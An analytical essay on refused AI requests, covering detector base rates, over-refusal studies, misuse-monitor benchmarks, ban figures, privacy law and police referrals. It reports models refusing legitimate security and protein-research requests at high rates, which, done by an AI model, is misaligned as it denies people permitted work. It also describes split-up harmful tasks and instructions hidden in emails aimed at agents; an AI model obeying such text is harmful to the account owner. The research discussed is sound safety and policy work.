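Suppose a service handles a million conversations and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. With the error rates for whole conversations, the detector would sort them like this:

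| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 941 | 54,346 | 55,287 |
| Not flagged | 59 | 944,654 | 944,713 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 941 of the 55,287 flags are right, or 1.7 percent. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the detector raises almost as many flags but only about 94 are right, or 0.17 percent. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

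where b is the base rate, c is the share of harmful conversations that the detector catches and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. In the researchers' own test, 45 percent of the conversations contained something harmful, so about 93 percent of the flags were right. The detector makes the same errors in both settings, but in the million conversations it has far more harmless ones to be wrong about.

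Both base rates here are assumptions, and the detector's test accuracy may not carry over to live traffic. In a separate test, it flagged only 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. If it still caught 94.1 percent of harmful conversations, about 14 percent of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. But it flagged 6.93 percent of the harmless conversations from real deployments in the main test set. With that false positive rate, only about 1.3 percent of its flags would be correct under the same assumptions.

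The test may also have been easier than real life. An AI judge supplied the labels, and the researchers left out segments where its answers conflicted. Those segments probably included many borderline requests, which reviewers most need help with.

A company can make flags more reliable by raising the detector's threshold for flagging a conversation. At a higher threshold, the detector flagged 0.98 percent of harmless conversations and caught 80.2 percent of harmful ones. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, about 7.6 percent of flags would be correct, but the detector would miss one harmful conversation in five, compared with one in seventeen at the lower threshold.

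Filters are often set broadly enough to block harmless requests, as Anthropic's were for Fable 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls this extra breadth a "safety margin" of requests it knows are "likely benign", and explains that it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It therefore expected many of the resulting refusals to involve people who had done nothing wrong.

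At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Suppose they triggered in 4 percent of sessions, and 1 session in 1,000 was malicious. Even if the safeguards had caught every malicious session, only 1 in 40 of the sessions that triggered them would have been malicious.

### What repeated flags add

Defenders of logging can reply that nobody proposes to judge a person by one flag. Repetition does help, and in the best case it helps a great deal. The detector flags harmful conversations about 17.3 times as often as harmless ones (94.1 divided by 5.44), so each flag multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 17.3:

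odds after n flags = odds before × 17.3ⁿ

If 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, the probability that a given user is malicious rises to about 23 percent after two flags and about 84 percent after three.

This calculation assumes that the flags are independent, meaning that an innocent user who has one flag is no more likely than any other innocent user to get a second. The assumption fails for people such as toxicology lecturers and security researchers, whose legitimate work repeatedly involves the subjects that set off the filter.

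Suppose 6 percent of innocent users work in computer security, and the detector flags 90 percent of their conversations but never flags any other innocent user. The average false alarm rate is still about 5.4 percent, but almost every innocent person with one flag will soon have three.

| Flags in a row | 1 in 1,000 malicious, independent flags | 1 in 10,000 malicious, independent flags | 1 in 1,000 malicious, all false alarms from one profession |
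|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.7% | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| Two | 23% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Three | 84% | 34% | 1.9% |

Real services must fall somewhere between the independent case and the one-profession case, and evidence suggests the clustering is substantial. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them, counting evasive answers as refusals.

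The researchers then compared each request with the ten most similar ones. The models refused 32.7 percent of the requests similar to one they had refused, compared with 12.3 percent of those similar to one they had answered. Refusal rates also varied with the students' tasks. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests about securing a system against attack and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. A student assigned to take apart malware would therefore build up a record of refusals that a teammate reading logs would not. The three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but newer filters that judge a request by its subject would have the same problem.

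Users who explain why they are asking may end up with more refusals on record. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6 percent of the others. Some of that gap could arise because people explain themselves more when they ask for something sensitive. But when Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to remove the claims of authorisation, the refusal rate for the group that had mentioned it fell to 13.7 percent. They suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

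A reviewer also can't conclude much from the number of flags on an account without knowing the number of conversations. Someone who has 200 harmless conversations a year would collect about eleven flags at a false-alarm rate of 5.44 percent, even if every flag were independent. The figures of 23 and 84 percent apply to people whose conversations the detector flags every time, so they could apply to someone with three flags from three conversations but not to someone with three flags from 300.

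Flags with different causes are stronger evidence than repeats of the same flag. An account might ask about a network intrusion, log in with a stolen key and reword a refused request ten times in an hour. A career in security research would explain only the question about the intrusion. Investigators look for combinations like this, so their conclusions can be much more reliable than the filter's initial flag.

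### Who is refused and for what

Measurements of excessive refusal depend heavily on the test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google several public sets of harmless prompts that look unsafe. The models now get nearly all the prompts in the classic sets right, but more specialised tests still produce many refusals. Researchers choose the prompts in the public sets to provoke mistakes, so the results don't measure how often models wrongly refuse ordinary users.

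In biology, whether a request is refused depends more on the model than on anything the user does. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests about designing and studying proteins. The requests came in groups of three that set the same task for an ordinary human protein, a target from a more dangerous organism, and either a toxin or a target from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. In May 2026, the models' refusal rates for requests about the ordinary human proteins ranged from 0 to 91.5 percent.

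These results also give a rough estimate of how much a refusal reveals about the person who asked. The last column of the table divides a model's refusal rate for the most dangerous group by its rate for the harmless group, in much the same way as the 17.3 for the cyber detector was calculated.

| Model | Refused, harmless targets | Refused, most dangerous targets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 1.04 |
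| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 27 |

A refusal by Kimi K2.6 reveals almost nothing about what the user asked for, while a refusal by Grok 4.20 is fairly strong evidence of a dangerous target. Refusals by Anthropic's newer model were weaker evidence than refusals by its older one, because the newer model refused far more harmless requests and the older one already refused every request in the most dangerous group. The ratio still describes the subject of the request, not the person who made it. Even the requests about dangerous organisms had a legitimate research purpose, so a refusal by Grok could be strong evidence that someone works with toxins without being any evidence that they mean harm.

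The stated reason for a refusal also reveals little about the person who asked. Three AI judges assigned a reason to each refusal, and it was "safety policy" for all but five of the 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from a filter with a few standard responses rather than from a model assessing each case.

How often safeguards trigger also changes with each release. In June, Anthropic retrained its hacking classifier to block one way around it, and accepted that the new version would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By September, Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

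Refusals of social and political topics also change, sometimes without announcement. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked them by automatically asking GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics. The study also ran the text through OpenAI's separate moderation filter. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent across the models.

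In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill that would let people sue anyone who sent abortion pills by post. The timing doesn't prove that the bill caused the change. But a user who submitted the same encyclopedia text about medication abortion in both months could have a refusal logged only in September, and some users have good reason to fear a record on that subject.

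There is less evidence on whether some groups get more mistaken refusals than others. Dai and colleagues cite earlier audits which found that automated moderation is more likely to wrongly flag text about identity, including speech by or about marginalised groups. They tested DeepSeek in English and Chinese, and it refused topics sensitive in China at high rates, while OpenAI's systems did not. That test compared companies and topics, so it doesn't establish whether the same service treats Chinese and English speakers differently when they ask the same harmless question.

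Unequal error rates would matter even if every group contained the same share of attackers. If a detector wrongly flagged one group's conversations twice as often, a flag on a member of that group would be only about half as likely to be right. A company that applied one threshold to everyone would investigate more innocent people from that group. Companies could compare error rates across languages without asking users who they are, since the language is visible in the text.

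### How monitors treat a refused request

A monitor is a second system that reads a conversation and scores how suspicious it is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tests how well monitors work when an AI agent can read email, open web pages and use other tools. The three Oxford researchers built about 6,200 artificial transcripts and tried 17 monitor set-ups on them. In some, the user splits a harmful project into steps that look innocent. In others, a third party hides a harmful instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

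When the researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts, most set-ups caught 78 to 96 percent of the split-up projects. They were worse at finding when the harm began. The monitors that judged the assistant's actions raised their first flag at the right time in only 33 to 50 percent of these transcripts, and most of the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. An early flag can help stop an attack, but it is weaker evidence about a person, because innocent people take many of the same preparatory steps.

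To test refusals, the researchers copied the harmful transcripts up to a certain point and had the assistant decline there. When the assistant refused at the first harmful step, monitors built to judge its actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the copies on most of the models tested. Another set-up, which judged the intent of the whole conversation, typically gave the message containing the refusal a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10.

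Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the assistant did nothing harmful. An investigator might reasonably disagree, since the user in these transcripts asked for help with a harmful project. But a score of 9 could mean that the assistant helped someone steal passwords or refused to, and a company that stores only the score can't tell which. It would need to record separately whether the assistant refused, as Anthropic's self-assessment method does.

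The hidden instructions raise a more serious problem, because the account's owner is the intended victim. When Google's Gemma 4 monitored for overall intent, its false alarm rate was at least 63 percent at every alarm level. The harmless transcripts in this part of the test showed the assistant refusing the hidden instruction and finishing the user's ordinary task. When the researchers told the monitor to judge the assistant's current action instead, it caught 99.7 percent of the successful attacks within the 10 percent limit on false alarms. A company that monitors for overall intent could therefore build up a suspicious record for someone who had only received a malicious email.

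One AI model wrote all the transcripts, and other AI models marked where the harm in the split-up projects began, so the exact figures may not hold for real users. The researchers also caution that their high overall scores don't show that monitors are ready to block real traffic. They don't report the share of flags that were right, because misuse is far more common in a benchmark than in deployment.

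### What ban and appeal figures can show

Companies' enforcement figures come from real accounts, but they measure bans and appeals, not how much a refusal reveals about the person who asked. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, which is 3.3 percent of the appeals and about 0.12 percent of the bans.

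Anthropic reversed about one ban for every 850 it made, but the share of bans that were mistakes could be higher. Most people who lose an account never appeal. A spammer with a hundred accounts has little reason to, but an innocent user may also give up, miss the notice or switch to another chatbot. Anthropic may also have rejected some appeals from innocent people, because a reviewer who sees the same ambiguous messages may repeat the mistake. Appeals also take time, so bans and reversals in the same six months may concern different accounts.

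The figures leave the number of mistaken bans very uncertain. It would be 1,700 if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, but about 47,000 if the people who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned and it judged every appeal correctly. The true number could be higher still if reviewers often upheld mistaken bans.

Earlier periods don't narrow the range. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024. A slightly larger share of appeals succeeded in that period. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. In the following six months, bans more than doubled while appeals rose by about half. Anthropic may have banned more automated accounts whose owners would never appeal, or more users may have decided that appealing was pointless.

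Readers can also learn little about refusals from these totals. Anthropic can ban people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country where it isn't available, and it does not report how many bans began with a refused request.

A random audit would be much more informative. Anthropic could pick 1,000 bans, whether or not anyone had appealed, and give each case to a reviewer who didn't know the original decision. If 3 percent were wrong, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. The reviewers could still make mistakes, but the sample would include people who had never complained. Publishing the results by reason for the ban would show whether biologists and security researchers are wrongly banned more often.

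### What each level of certainty could justify

If 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, the Reflection AI detector flags about 58 harmless conversations for each harmful one it catches. Any automatic response to a single flag should therefore be mild enough to impose on 58 innocent people to reach one attacker. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the number is closer to 580.

Repairing a filter passes this test easily because it requires no judgement about the user. A company can also justify sending a single request to a weaker model based on one flag, as long as that model can do most of what people need and the company doesn't count the switch against the user.

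Reading a conversation because of a single flag is harder to justify, because reviewers can clear innocent people only by reading what they wrote. In the example of a million conversations, staff who took two minutes to review each flag would need more than 1,800 hours to find 941 harmful conversations.

A second automated check could reduce both the reviewers' work and the intrusion on privacy. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would cut the number of conversations to review from about 55,000 to about 3,800 and lose only 56 of the harmful ones. About 23 percent of the remaining conversations would be harmful. Few pairs of checks are likely to be that independent, so a company should measure the improvement on its own traffic before relying on it.

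If the probability that a user is an attacker is around 23 percent, acting on it affects roughly three innocent people for each attacker. That could justify a human review with strict access rules, a request for proof of the user's profession, or a temporary limit on the most dangerous functions, but not closing an account that someone depends on for work. A verified toxicologist could then get the limit removed, and the company could stop counting refusals with the same innocent cause as new evidence.

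Even after three independent flags, the chance that a user is malicious would be 84 percent, which is too low for an automatic ban because about one in six banned users would be innocent. If all 1.45 million of Anthropic's bans had that error rate, more than 230,000 would have been mistakes. A company should base a ban on what a reviewer finds in the conversations and the account's behaviour, such as a working attack on a named victim, and not on the number of refusals. If waiting could put lives at risk, it could suspend the account first and review it within hours. Privacy groups are therefore right that a refusal doesn't prove malice, but it can still be a sensible place to start an investigation, as defenders argue, provided that the company also collects evidence that could clear the user.

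## Whether users have consented and what privacy law allows

AI companies can point out that their users accepted terms that permit monitoring. That acceptance is real consent only if users know what they are agreeing to, agree to that particular purpose, and can say no without losing something they reasonably need. European law similarly requires that consent be informed, specific and freely given, and that people be able to withdraw it.

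### What users agree to

Suppose the nursing student who asked about painkillers lives in Ireland and uses ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, she enters a contract by accepting the terms or just by using the service. An August 2026 version of OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" among the company's ways of preventing misuse. If she read that sentence, she would know that OpenAI might check her question, but not that software might label it as self-harm or how long OpenAI would keep the label.

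A company can publish everything about its data practices and still have users who don't know what it keeps. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American developers. Each developer spread its rules over several documents, at least six in OpenAI's case. Earlier research cited in the paper found that consumers rarely read privacy policies and would need hundreds of hours to do so.

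General terms also bundle purposes together. Under the GDPR, a person consents to "one or more specific purposes", but one click on a chatbot's terms may cover answering questions, personalising the service and looking for criminals. Flagging a conversation can also change what it is used for. In an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic promised not to train its models on users' conversations, except those flagged for safety review. If a classifier flagged a conversation by mistake, the user could therefore have lost that protection.

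In May 2026, Canadian regulators rejected OpenAI's argument that users had given implied consent to training on their chats. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes the inquiry by the federal regulator and three provincial ones. Three of the four regulators found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because the chats could contain sensitive information and users would not have expected this use of them, including the possibility that human trainers would read them.

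The inquiry concerned training on chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not abuse-monitoring logs. A question about an overdose is just as sensitive in a safety log, but people may be less surprised that a company monitors chats for crime than that it trains on them. Expectations also change, and the federal commissioner took into account that the public had learned more about AI since ChatGPT's launch. Awkwardly, this approach could benefit a company that acts without clear consent, because the longer it does so, the more people come to expect it.

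Most users can't refuse monitoring without giving up the service. That is a small loss for someone who plans holidays with a chatbot and can switch to another, but a large one for a student whose course requires a particular tool. Businesses have more choice. Anthropic's customers with temporary zero retention can decline storage, but Anthropic still applies its usage policy and real-time classifiers to all their traffic.

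### What users learn when a refusal happens

A refusal would be a natural time to tell users about the record. Anthropic and OpenAI both show some users notices about model switches or flags, but neither company's published descriptions of these notices include a promise to tell users how long it will keep the exchange or how to dispute the flag. An ordinary text refusal may contain only an apology.

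A dispute over human reviewers in September 2026 showed how hard it can be to establish what users know. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 404 Media investigation into contractors whom OpenAI pays to rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes roughly where the user lives. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, but the company didn't point to a help page until after the article appeared.

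A company has the same duty to inform people whether contractors are rating answers, as these were, or looking for attackers. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who may receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. In the United States, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has yet decided whether it did.

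### People who never accepted the terms

An employee may use a chatbot under a contract that only the employer has signed. In an archived version of its privacy policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it may have no contract with the people who use its commercial services, and relied on its own legitimate interests as its legal basis instead. Asking employees for consent would not solve the problem, because European regulators have long doubted that people can freely refuse a request from their employer.

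When an online service relies on consent, European law requires a parent's permission for children below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) points out that providers need records to prove they have this permission, which means keeping more data about the child. The paper recommends using a child's messages only for the immediate conversation, but also recommends monitoring for signs of distress or self-harm. A parent's permission doesn't resolve that conflict, and a fourteen-year-old who asks about self-harm may want above all to keep the question from that parent.

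A prompt can also contain information about someone who has never used the service, such as the colleague in the office worker's cruel poem. *One-stop-shop Case Digest Legitimate interest* (McIntyre, 2026), which covers European decisions, describes a Belgian case about a social network that collected details from its users' address books. The network argued that non-users should expect this because WhatsApp, Gmail and LinkedIn did something similar. The regulator replied that every company needs a legal basis for handling non-users' data, whatever its competitors do.

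The person who wrote a prompt and the person named in it may want opposite things. If a man asks a chatbot how to track his former partner, he will probably want the company to delete its record of the refusal. She might want the record kept as evidence, but she is unlikely to know it exists.

### How European law allows monitoring without consent

Consent is one of six legal bases for handling personal data under the GDPR. *Breaking the illusion* (2025), a paper on consent violations, cites the British regulator's advice that consent is not always the most appropriate basis. It is poorly suited to abuse monitoring because people can withdraw it, and attackers would have the most reason to do so. Anthropic has instead listed detecting misuse among its "legitimate interests".

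A company can rely on legitimate interests only if it or a specific third party has a lawful interest, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the person concerned do not outweigh it. Children's interests get particular weight. McIntyre's examples come from taxis, shops and social networks, so applying them to refused AI requests involves some guesswork.

An AI company can probably show that it has a lawful interest in logging refused requests. The GDPR's introductory notes mention fraud prevention, network security and reporting possible crimes to the authorities. Regulators have also accepted that online services may try to keep banned users from returning.

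But a private company can't rely on a general claim to be protecting the public. Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to give them a digital identity, said it was protecting internet users in general, and the Bavarian regulator rejected that argument. The Court of Justice has also held that a company with a mainly economic interest can't normally justify collecting data by a wish to prevent crimes unrelated to its business. An AI company can reply that it is preventing misuse of its own product, but that argument would be much weaker if the company searched chats for evidence of burglaries that had nothing to do with the chatbot.

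Necessity is harder to establish. A company fails this condition if it could achieve its aim just as well in a less intrusive way. The Berlin regulator applied this test to a business that required customers' phone numbers, partly so it could ask them about suspected fraud, and found that the business could just block the suspicious transaction.

A refusal already blocks the request, so an AI company has to explain why it also needs a record. The best reason is that attackers try again, as the Iranian surveillance developer did. That justifies keeping recent requests for comparison, but not keeping every refusal under the user's name for years.

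Worldcoin wanted to keep iris codes after people closed their accounts, so that anyone banned from a connected service could not come back under a new identity. The Bavarian regulator objected that "every user is placed under general suspicion" and suggested that Worldcoin ask the services whether a particular person was banned. By the same reasoning, an AI company should have a specific reason to keep a user's refused requests longer than its ordinary logs.

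The last condition, the balance of interests, depends partly on what users reasonably expect. Swedish regulators allowed an online shop to send order details to a fraud-prevention service, even though the shop's notice was too vague, because people who buy on credit can expect such checks. Czech regulators ruled against an antivirus company that passed on the browsing histories of about 100 million users, who had installed the software to protect their privacy. The regulators treated the public outcry as evidence that users were surprised. A company that sells its chatbot as a confidant would probably find it harder to defend extensive monitoring than one that sells a coding tool.

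### One refused question under the GDPR

If the student's question about a fatal dose goes into an abuse-monitoring log, the GDPR bars the company from freely reusing it for advertising and lets the company keep it only for as long as it's needed to find misuse. Polish regulators ruled against a bank that kept a former customer's details for six years in case of a legal claim, though nothing suggested there would be one. Anthropic, which keeps classifier scores for up to seven years, would similarly have to explain what a score from 2026 could still reveal about misuse in 2033.

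The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that information can count as sensitive even if it reveals such a fact only indirectly. The label "possible self-harm" would probably qualify as health data because it suggests the student may be suicidal, even though she never described her health.

A company that relies on legitimate interests to use sensitive data also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or a national law that serves a substantial public interest. The exception for saving lives applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it doesn't cover the student, who can. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, stressed in July 2026 that there is no general exemption, according to Europrivacy.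 The board was discussing data collected from websites, not chat logs.

AI companies can argue that they don't set out to collect health data and can't control what people type. That defence is reasonable for the user's question, but weaker for a label that the company's own software created. The rules on sensitive data seem to be the part of the GDPR that is hardest to reconcile with a log of self-harm flags.

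The GDPR also limits decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A single refusal would rarely be serious enough. An automatic ban might be serious enough if the student needed the account for her course, and she could then demand that a person review it. The rule might still apply if an employee briefly checked the ban before it took effect. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A safety score that reviewers almost always follow might count for the same reason.

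The European Commission has proposed changes to this rule, but the member states' first compromise appeared to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on a position. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which matters for logs that identify people by a code instead of a name. The final text has yet to be negotiated, so the existing GDPR still applies.

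The GDPR lets the student ask for a copy of her data, including the label. Because the company relies on legitimate interests, she can also object to its use of the data. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue, and if it has none, she can have the data erased. An active investigation into a series of attacks would probably be a compelling reason, but a flag that a reviewer had already dismissed would not.

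### When a label suggests a crime

If the student had asked how to make an illegal drug, the log might have recorded an "attempted drug-production request". That label would reveal little about her health, but it could count as data about a criminal offence. Article 10 of the GDPR allows private organisations to handle such data only under official control or where a law authorises it.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, interprets the equivalent rule in UK law as covering suspicions and unproven allegations as well as convictions. Its *What is ‘criminal offence data’?* gives the example of a shop manager who suspects an employee of stealing from the till and collects CCTV footage and shift records. The file counts as criminal-offence data even though the theft is unproven.

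The label "Attempted weapons request" resembles the manager's file because it describes someone as having tried to do something wrong. But asking about weapons is often legal, and a chatbot may decline for reasons unrelated to the law. A more neutral label, such as "weapons topic, declined", would be more accurate, but it might still fall under the rule because the ICO's definition also covers data used specifically to learn about someone's criminal behaviour. Even a neutral label could therefore become criminal-offence data if an investigator used it to look for a suspect.

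No EU court or regulator appears to have decided whether such labels fall under Article 10. If they do, the consequences would vary by country. The ICO's *Criminal offence data* lists 28 conditions under which British organisations can handle this information, including preventing unlawful acts and safeguarding people at risk. A British company could probably use one of them for serious cases. In an EU country without a comparable law, a company might have no legal basis for keeping the same label.

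Companies that share warnings about attackers should be particularly careful. The ICO gives the example of a business breaking the rule by keeping a "blocklist" of convicted people for other companies in its industry. The example doesn't match exactly, because a shared list of people whose requests chatbots had refused would contain suspicions instead of convictions. But the people on that list would have even less chance to clear their names.

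### The American approach

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company there doesn't usually need a legal basis to record a refused request. It mainly has to tell people what it does and keep to that. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. It has made three companies that trained AI on personal data delete the data and the resulting algorithms, but by 2025 it had not brought a privacy case against a large chatbot developer, according to King and colleagues.

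States have filled part of the gap. King and colleagues count 19 that have passed consumer privacy laws since California's took effect in 2020. California's law lets residents see, correct and delete the personal data that companies collect, and limit the use of sensitive information, but it doesn't prohibit the collection. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to see one's data covers inferences a company draws about a consumer. A Californian student could therefore ask to see a label such as "possible self-harm" as well as her own words.

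The student might not be able to have the record deleted. California lets companies keep data that they reasonably need for security, and a company could easily argue that a safety log qualifies. But the law also requires companies to collect and keep data only in proportion to their purpose, so the argument in California may resemble the European one. In a state with no such law, she would depend on the company's promises and general consumer protection law.

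Enforcement so far has focused on other uses of chats. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that New York served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on advertising, user data and protections for minors. OpenAI said it was cooperating. The investigation could reveal more about the company's logs, but refusals are not among its announced subjects.

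### Whether companies can judge their own necessity

The ethical case for monitoring without consent is similar to the legal case in Europe. If a company needed everyone's consent, attackers would say no, and the people they target would lose the protection that monitoring provides. Banks look for fraud without asking customers before each check, and few people object.

Since consent can't justify this kind of monitoring, the company needs other justifications. It should monitor only where necessary, in proportion to the danger, and in a way that lets people challenge mistakes. Anthropic's refusal labels cover both biological harm and help with building competing AI models. Reading a user's messages is equally intrusive in both cases, but these conditions support monitoring for biological harm much more strongly because it might prevent an epidemic.

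Companies decide for themselves whether they need to keep these records. Forrester observes that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of Fable 5's safeguards "without any real public governance structure". In the 2026 dispute over retention, Anthropic treated 30 days of records as necessary for its strongest models, then exempted some business customers after they objected. Consumers, who have much less bargaining power, got no comparable offer.

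Anthropic could fairly reply that a measure is necessary until a less intrusive one exists, and that it was building one. Even so, its customers were more effective than any regulator at testing whether the measure was necessary. The Canadian regulators published their findings in May 2026, more than a year after OpenAI had retired the last of the models they examined. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, partly for lacking a legal basis, but AI CERTs reports that a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026.

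### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a notice at the moment of refusal. It could tell the student that a filter declined her question, how long the company will keep a record, and where she can dispute it. The notice would come too late to count as consent to that record, but she would know about the logging before typing her next question. An attacker would learn little from the notice, since the refusal already shows that the request was blocked. For questions about self-harm, the notice should start with the crisis line and put the details about records behind a link, so that it doesn't scare off someone who needs help.

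OpenAI has promised the Canadian regulators that it will notify people who use ChatGPT on the web without signing in. Before their first prompt, it will tell them that it may review their chats and use them for training. This notice comes earlier than one shown after a refusal, but it is more general. Users would benefit from both, because people forget general warnings and a refusal notice concerns something they have just done.

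Seeing which of their prompts were flagged would help users find mistakes, but companies don't make it easy. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Data retention policy in chatgpt*, Sunny12 asked how long the company keeps flagged prompts after a user deletes an account. A reply said there was no fixed period. Sunny12 then asked which of their prompts were affected, and the thread contains no answer. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI's export tool didn't always include everything the company held about a user. OpenAI agreed to make exports easier to read and to tell users how to challenge what they find.

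Explaining a flag in detail could help attackers, but a company can disclose the flag's category, date and consequences without revealing the rule that triggered it. A Lithuanian case about the second-hand clothing marketplace Vinted suggests that complete secrecy is hard to defend. Vinted had made some users' posts less visible without telling them, and a court ruled in 2025 that people have a right to know what they did wrong, so that they can stop or defend themselves. OpenAI's practice of giving higher-risk accounts a more restrictive model could raise the same issue if OpenAI doesn't tell the account holders.

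Workers also use their right to access data. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their data under European law to defend their employment rights. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposed GDPR reform would weaken workers' data rights. A nurse whose hospital reviews her flagged questions to an AI might need those rights to find out what it has on file.

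People can appeal a decision only if they know about it, and most find out only when they lose an account. An Estonian case offers a practical model. A ride-hailing company let drivers rate passengers without an adequate legal basis or a clear explanation. After the regulator intervened, the company explained how ratings worked, how long it kept them and what a bad one could lead to. It also limited which employees could see ratings, let passengers challenge them, and let those who lost their accounts ask for a human review. The regulator then accepted the system without requiring consent.

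An AI company could copy most of this. To keep the work manageable, it could have people review only the flags that restrict an account and let minor flags expire.

Early deletion protects even people who never notice or complain about a flag. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, recommends storing chat logs only briefly by default. For refusals, a sensible rule would be to delete unreviewed flags with the ordinary logs, delete dismissed flags immediately, and keep longer only those a human reviewer has confirmed. The company would lose some evidence of slow attacks, but it would no longer keep unreviewed suspicions about people long-term.

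An outside audit is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses companies deciding for themselves whether they need to keep records. OpenAI has agreed to send the Canadian regulators quarterly reports, with evidence, until it has met its commitments. Those commitments don't cover abuse-monitoring logs, but regulators could ask for the same kind of evidence about the logs. An auditor could count how many investigations relied on records more than 30 days old and how many flags turned out to be wrong. Anthropic would struggle to defend keeping scores for seven years if almost no investigation had used one more than a year old.

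## When companies report users to the police by choice

A referral is a report about a user that a provider makes to the police or another authority on its own initiative, rather than in response to a warrant. Users who lose an account can appeal to the company, but they may not find out about a referral until officers arrive. OpenAI and Anthropic both make referrals when they think a user may hurt someone. In 2026, OpenAI faced a public outcry because it had not reported Jesse Van Rootselaar before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Later that year, police went to the homes of two users Anthropic had reported, a man who said he had been joking and a woman who said she used Claude as a diary.

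### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and passed it to staff. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had to decide whether Van Rootselaar had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police.

About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed her messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Some saw a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but the managers decided not to. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI banned the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" but did not think the messages met its threshold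 for a referral to police, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

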